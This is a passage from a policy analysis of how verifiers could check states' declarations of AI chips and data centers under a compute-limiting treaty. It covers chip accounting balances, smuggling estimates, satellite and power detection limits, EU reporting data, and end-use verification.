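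Worked examples in an annex take less effort to use because nobody has to ask. One could state that two servers with exactly 16 H100s are, or are not, declarable, which would close a gap in MIRI's draft. The examples would have to be part of the binding text, unlike the British guidance on *Export of nuclear equipment material and technology trigger list requirements*, which warns that it is not a statement of law. Examples also take time to negotiate, and a state may argue that a case missing from them is exempt. Stating that the examples are only illustrations would weaken that argument, but it would also remove some of the certainty they provide.

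Some export control groups have written handbooks to help officials match objects to list entries. When Evans wrote, only the handbook for missile technology was public. Evans suggests that governments may value some ambiguity in the published lists, since fuller descriptions could help someone build a weapon. Showing officials how to calculate a cluster's TPP carries little of this risk, so the parties to an AI agreement could probably publish their handbook.

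A safe harbour goes further by treating a state as compliant if it has taken specified steps, such as sending questionnaires to large data centers and checking import records. Officials would know when they had done enough, but they would have little reason to do more, even if operators learned to build data centers just too small to receive a questionnaire. Giving the safe harbour an expiry date would at least force the parties to review the steps.

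The parties could also oblige states to answer the verifier's questions. In the American system, a company has 30 days to respond when the Bureau of Industry and Security asks for information, and can get one extension of up to 30 more. If it cannot supply the information, it must explain why. Failure to respond could lead to an investigation of its records. If a treaty gave the state 60 days to answer, the state would have no time to review the reply of a company that used its full extension, so the international deadline should be longer, perhaps 90 days. Questions take up staff time and can serve as a pretext for probing a rival's industry. Requiring the verifier to give a reason for each question would make it harder to use them as a pretext.

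States will make mistakes in their declarations, so they need a way to correct them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *15 CFR Part 783* provides for amended reports, and separately for reports containing information that the rules turn out not to require. An AI agreement could let states add or remove sites without penalty for a limited period. A dishonest government could then leave a site out and add it only after inspectors found it. Syria's 20 amendments show how long corrections can go on. The parties could therefore waive penalties only for corrections made before the verifier asked about the site, and allow a longer period for first declarations and for states still building their registers.

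None of these procedures resolves a disagreement in which both sides are certain they are right. Courts settle such disputes within a country, but Chayes and Chayes note that compulsory settlement is not generally available between states. An AI agreement could give a technical body the power to decide whether a new chip is an accelerator, or whether two linked sites are one cluster. Each decision would turn a vague standard into a rule for later cases.

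Governments would have to accept that a body they did not control could enlarge their duties. Either main rival could block a decision that needed the consent of both, but without that requirement the losing state might ignore the result. Aarne and Petrie expect countries to renegotiate technical thresholds continually, partly because such a system could not physically stop a country that makes its own chips from rejecting a limit. Governments would more easily accept a body that could rule only on classifications, within 60 days, and only for future declarations, so that a new reading could not turn a past omission into a violation. While a case was pending, the state would declare the disputed hardware and record its objection. It would lose some secrecy if it later won, but it could not hide a cluster by prolonging the dispute.

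## Can a verifier tell that a declaration is complete?

An inspector who finds 300 accelerators in an undeclared building has found an omission only if the state had a duty to declare them. How much the inspector must prove depends on the treaty's wording. If the treaty names the chips, reading the labels is enough. If it sets a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, the inspector must also add up the chips' computing power and show that they form a single cluster. If it has an end-use clause, someone must establish what the operator did with the chips.

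Confirming that nothing is missing is harder still. Inspectors in Syria had no independent total to compare with the declaration. Without one, a verifier needs to search so thoroughly that it would probably have found any missing site.

### Balancing the books for listed chips

A closed list covers objects that manufacturers and customs offices also count. For each listed chip, their records and the declaration should fit a simple equation:

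produced + imported − exported − destroyed − declared = unexplained.

If the state declared everything and all the records are right, the result is zero. Nuclear inspectors draw up a similar balance for uranium and plutonium. The table gives invented figures for one state, covering every listed chip since the first went on sale. The errors are 95 percent limits.

| Entry | Chips | Possible error |
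|---|---|---|
| Produced | 400,000 | ± 8,000 |
| Imported | 900,000 | ± 45,000 |
| Exported | 250,000 | ± 12,500 |
| Destroyed | 50,000 | ± 10,000 |
| Declared, and counted by inspectors | 960,000 | none |
| **Unexplained** | **40,000** | **± 48,000** |

Errors with separate causes partly cancel, so the verifier takes the square root of the sum of their squares, which is about 48,000. The true remainder could then be anywhere from −8,000 to 88,000, so the state may have declared everything or may be hiding enough chips for several large clusters.

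Most of the uncertainty comes from the import records, which are accurate only to within 5 percent. If the manufacturers' serial numbers reduced that error to 1 percent, the combined error would fall to about 20,000 chips and the remainder would lie between 20,000 and 60,000. The verifier could then tell the state that at least 20,000 chips needed an explanation.

The explanation might be innocent, since chips spend time in transit and in distributors' warehouses, and owners throw broken ones away without telling anyone. Nvidia alone held $21 billion of inventory at the end of 2025, about 30 percent of its recent quarterly sales, according to the *Methodology* for data on chip owners from Epoch AI, a research organization that publishes estimates of the world's AI hardware. Installation can also take weeks or months after delivery. An agreement should therefore set the same date for every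 entry in the balance and specify who declares chips in transit that day.

A state that makes its own chips could also understate production. The verifier might detect this by checking the factory's supplies, since Koopmanschap and Barten note that only three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory these chips need. They also argue that once an agreement tracks every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, inspectors need to search only for chips that existed before the agreement took effect. But 20.2 million chips already exist worldwide, and a 1 percent error in that total would be 202,000 chips.

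### How much of the world's stock can researchers account for?

Koopmanschap and Barten take that total from Epoch AI, which linked 15.7 million of the chips, or 78 percent, to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies or unidentified owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these too, leaving on the order of a million chips untraced. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the size of any hidden cluster.

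The bound is less certain than it looks, because nobody tracked the 15.7 million chips individually. Epoch AI started from Nvidia's statements that its biggest cloud customers account for about half of its data center revenue. It then divided that revenue among companies using analysts' estimates, and compared the results with what the companies spend on equipment. The evidence is better for a few owners. For example, CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported in a stock market filing that it had 250,000 GPUs at the end of 2024.

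A single assumption can change such estimates considerably. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records a revision to the assumed profit margins of Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs. The revision raised the estimated number of TPUs by about 5 percent but their estimated computing capacity by 36 percent, because it implied that more of them were advanced models. This kind of error therefore affects an agreement that counts chips less than one that counts TPP. A verifier with access to the manufacturers' order books could avoid much of the error.

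Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't show which state should declare it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks ownership but not location, and American cloud companies often build data centers abroad. The data are most useful for deciding whom to ask. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the computing capacity Epoch AI tracks.

Researchers have located far fewer chips than they have assigned to owners. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a figure of 15 percent for the share of chips in facilities that Epoch AI had identified. Coverage has since grown. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put it at 44 percent of global AI computing capacity in September 2026, across 86 sites, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the same database gives 46 percent for 3 December, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. The newer figures measure computing capacity instead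 of the number of chips, so they are not strictly comparable with the 15 percent.

The database covers 96 sites by Epoch AI's latest count, and together they hold nearly half of the world's AI computing capacity. This concentration is encouraging for a verifier, but most of the sites are in the United States, where companies publicize their projects and many local governments put building permits online. A government that wanted to hide a site would not publicize the project or post its permits.

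### Chips that go missing between two countries

Chip smuggling into China has already left an unexplained remainder. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90 percent confidence, that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total computing capacity. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000, and the rest of the range allows for undetected smuggling. The top of the range is more than five times the bottom, even though Epoch AI and many journalists have worked on the question.

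Trade statistics offer an independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Nuclear analysts look for the same kind of mismatch between export and import reports. Epoch AI calls the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though two customs offices can also classify or value the same goods differently. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found a consistent pattern of diversion in six months of government records. It counted only chips that the documents mention explicitly and believes the true volume is almost certainly higher.

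Smuggling also makes the gap appear in the wrong country. If a manufacturer ships 1,000 chips to Malaysia and a trader sends them on to China without paperwork, Malaysia's balance will show 1,000 imported chips that were neither recorded as exports nor declared. China has no record of importing the chips, so if it declared them, its remainder would fall to −1,000, and the verifier could match this with Malaysia's remainder of 1,000. If China left them out, its balance would look normal, and the verifier would know that the chips had disappeared after reaching Malaysia but could not tell from the records where they went. The equation therefore works best when all the countries along a trade route take part.

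### Finding a cluster from outside

When a declaration rule exempts small groups of chips, a verifier cannot check compliance just by comparing the number of chips declared with the number on record. Suppose the records show 100,000 H100s in a country that declares 92,000. The other 8,000 could be in 500 separate sets of 16, which MIRI's 16-chip threshold exempts, or in a single secret hall. The verifier has to find out where the chips are to know which.

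A data center is easiest to recognize by its cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how this sign weakens as the site gets smaller.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible outside | Other users of similar equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
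| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43 percent of US commercial buildings |

The largest of these sites stands out because it has a lot of cooling for its size. It fits into about 2,000 square meters, and only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower. The smallest site fits inside a 12-meter shipping container. Sixteen H100s need roughly 20 kilowatts, about as much as three home chargers for electric cars.

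Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can detect most sites above about 10 MW if nobody is hiding them, and that detection gets much harder below that size. They rely heavily on one study, in which Joshua Clymer (2025) tested a classifier for satellite images on facilities of known capacity. The classifier recognized every data center above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

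Four facilities are too few to establish a limit. Even a classifier that recognized half of all small data centers would miss four in a row about once in 16 tries. The test also included no facilities between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real limit could be well below 10. A verifier also needs to know how often the classifier flags other buildings by mistake. If a search covered a million buildings and wrongly flagged 1 percent of them, inspectors would have to rule out 10,000 buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10 MW figure rests on a single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

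The figure may also be optimistic. Epoch AI reports that the standard Amazon data center has no obvious cooling fans outside, although it can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips give off more heat. It also warns that its database misses many sites below 100 MW. Its researchers usually learn of a data center from the news, a company announcement or an existing database before they look for it on satellite images. For example, they found Amazon's sites in Madison County, Mississippi, after reading that the company was building there. Such finds are good evidence that satellite images can confirm a tip, but weaker evidence that analysts could use them to search a whole country without one.

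Other methods have similar limits:

- **Electricity use.** A 10 MW load that runs day and night is visible to the power company, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have such loads too. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency sites with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. The verifier would need the power company's cooperation, and a state could run its own generators.
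- **Aircraft and drones.** They take sharper pictures than satellites, but only with access to the state's airspace.
- **Network traffic.** The heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the cluster, and an operator can disconnect the cluster from outside networks altogether.
- **Vibration and noise sensors.** They can help confirm a suspected underground site, but someone has to place them nearby first.

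Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider the largest ones difficult to hide. Nobody can check a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents from outside, because it is about 1/600 of the size below which even unconcealed sites are difficult to detect.

The smallest visible site will probably also hold more computing power over time, because satellites and power companies detect sites by their heat and electricity use, and newer chips do more computing with the same power. Epoch AI's figures imply that 10 MW can run about 6,800 H100s with their servers and networks. The same power can run about 4,800 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which together have the computing power of roughly 12,000 H100s.

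Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips through the supply chain over searching for secret data centers. Chip records and satellite searches can still support each other. If a reliable accounting of chips leaves only 3,000 unexplained, the state cannot be hiding a site with 10,000, and the verifier can concentrate on smaller sites.

### The European Union's reporting duty for data centers

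The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive already requires operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to report every year on energy use, computing equipment and data traffic. According to the EUDCA, the industry's European association, the first reports were due on 15 September 2024, and later ones are due in May. The duty covers all kinds of data centers and is unrelated to arms control. At Epoch AI's estimate of about 1.47 kilowatts per H100, including the chip's share of server and network power, the threshold corresponds to roughly 340 H100s.

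About 770 facilities reported in the first round, around 36 percent of those required to, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*, which summarizes the European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025). Nearly two-thirds did not report, even though the threshold is a plain number and most of the operators are ordinary companies in friendly countries.

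Uptime Institute (2026), which advises and certifies data centers, reports that several of the largest cloud companies, worried about confidentiality, refused to submit data and told landlords not to report any building in which they were the only tenant. Confusion about the rule therefore does not seem to be the main reason reports are missing. The European Commission had promised to keep individual reports secret, but the Netherlands passed a law to publish its operators' data and posted all the forms for 2024. Uptime Institute (2025) had already reported that operators feared other countries would do the same.

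Participation may improve after the first year. Still, the companies that refused are probably among the largest owners of AI chips, so the reports may cover an even smaller share of Europe's AI hardware than of its buildings. The problem would be worse under an international agreement, because a register of AI clusters would be valuable to spies and military planners. However, governments can compel companies to report, and would have a stronger reason to do so under a treaty.

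The 36 percent is an estimate, because it depends on a separate guess that the EU has somewhat more than 2,000 data centers above the threshold. If there were 2,500, the share would be 31 percent. Officials can't tell from either number which buildings are missing. An arms control verifier would have to compile a list of addresses without relying on the operators who had failed to report.

### What people use the chips for

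Baker and colleagues divide the search for undeclared computing into two tasks: accounting for everything that known data centers do, and ruling out hidden data centers and large scattered collections of chips. For a closed list or an aggregate threshold, the first task is easy because inspectors can visit the known sites and count the hardware. An end-use clause leaves both tasks unsolved. A state could show inspectors a hall with 4,000 H100s and falsely claim that nobody trains models there.

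Inspectors have nothing to count in this case, because an accelerator that has trained a model looks the same as one that has answered customers' questions. Power use and network traffic may differ between the two kinds of work. But Scher and Thiergart expect that verifiers will find it difficult to tell them apart by power consumption if the operator is trying to deceive them, unless inspectors also get temporary access to the code.

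A more promising method is to account for the chips' working hours. The operator keeps a register of everything the chips do, and the verifier checks parts of it, for example by rerunning some of the declared work. The operator then has to show that the remaining hours are too few for a forbidden training run. Over 30 days, 4,000 H100s have 2.88 million chip-hours. If the register accounts for 2.7 million of them, 180,000 remain, enough for about 3 × 10^23 operations at half the chips' peak speed. That is below the 10^24 operations above which MIRI's draft treaty bans training runs, but about three times its separate limit of 10^23 for post-training, the further training of an existing model. A register that accounts for almost 94 percent of the hours would therefore still leave enough for a serious violation.

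This method also needs equipment that does not yet exist in a reliable form. The verifier needs a data center that both sides trust to rerun another country's work without stealing it. Baker and colleagues are optimistic that built-in chip features, network taps and power sensors could eventually give confidence in compliance, but they expect that states could get around them until research has advanced substantially. Their analysis concerns activities that use thousands of chips for months, so it gives little reason for confidence about small clusters.

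An end-use clause also limits what inspectors can check. If states have to declare only hardware used for training, and inspectors may visit only declared sites, they cannot check the sites that a state says are not used for training. The verifier would need a right to visit other data centers, or the state would have to declare all of them and give the use of each. Either way, the agreement would have to identify those data centers by something other than their use.

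In the near future, the verifier would depend mainly on people and documents. Baker and colleagues propose whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence, all of which can help with both known and hidden sites. An engineer can say that a cluster trains models, which satellite images can't show. Inspectors can interview several engineers separately and compare their accounts with job logs, rental contracts and research papers.

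How well insider reporting works depends on how many people know about a secret project and how loyal they are. Suppose, as an invented example, that each of 200 employees had a 1 percent chance of reporting the project in a given year, and that each decided independently. The chance that at least one would report it that year is about 87 percent. With ten employees, it falls to about 10 percent. A government hiding a project could choose staff for their loyalty, threaten their families or coach them before interviews. Governments would also have to protect the people who came forward. Intelligence agencies may also know of a secret project but be unwilling to show their evidence to other parties, who then have to decide whether to believe the claim without seeing the evidence.

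### Wider duties, smaller sites

The more hardware a declaration must cover, the smaller the share of it a verifier can usually check. For example, a hypothetical country has 100,000 H100-equivalents. Five data centers have 16,000 each, 30 have 500 each, and 50 have 80 each. The remaining 1,000 are in sets of 16 or fewer. None of the sites is secret, but the verifier can use only satellite images.

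| Threshold (H100-equivalents) | Sites to declare | Share of computing power | Sites the verifier could probably find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5 | 80% | 5 |
| 400 | 35 | 95% | 5 |
| 16 | 85 | 99% | 5 |

Lowering the threshold from 10,000 to 16 requires the state to declare 80 more sites, but it does not add any of them to the verifier's list. The state could leave out all 80, and a satellite search would probably not reveal the omission. An end-use clause that covered any hardware would extend the duty to declare even further, to gaming cards and office computers that no chip balance includes.

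A duty to declare may still be worth having even if it is too broad to check. An honest state will report its small sites, and the other parties can then visit them. If a defector reveals a small undeclared cluster, the parties can call it a violation, which they could not do if the agreement had exempted it. But a careful state may expose all its small sites while a dishonest rival hides its own, and neither can prove what the other has done. Negotiators may also mistake a long declaration for a complete one.

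The trade-off does not hold for every kind of widening. A duty to declare every listed chip is wider than one that exempts sets of 16, but it is easier to audit. In the country that declared 92,000 of its 100,000 H100s, the exemption made the missing 8,000 impossible to interpret. Without it, the country would have to give an address for each of them, perhaps 500 addresses. If a tenth of the addresses were false, inspectors who visited 30 at random would have about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one without the declared chips.
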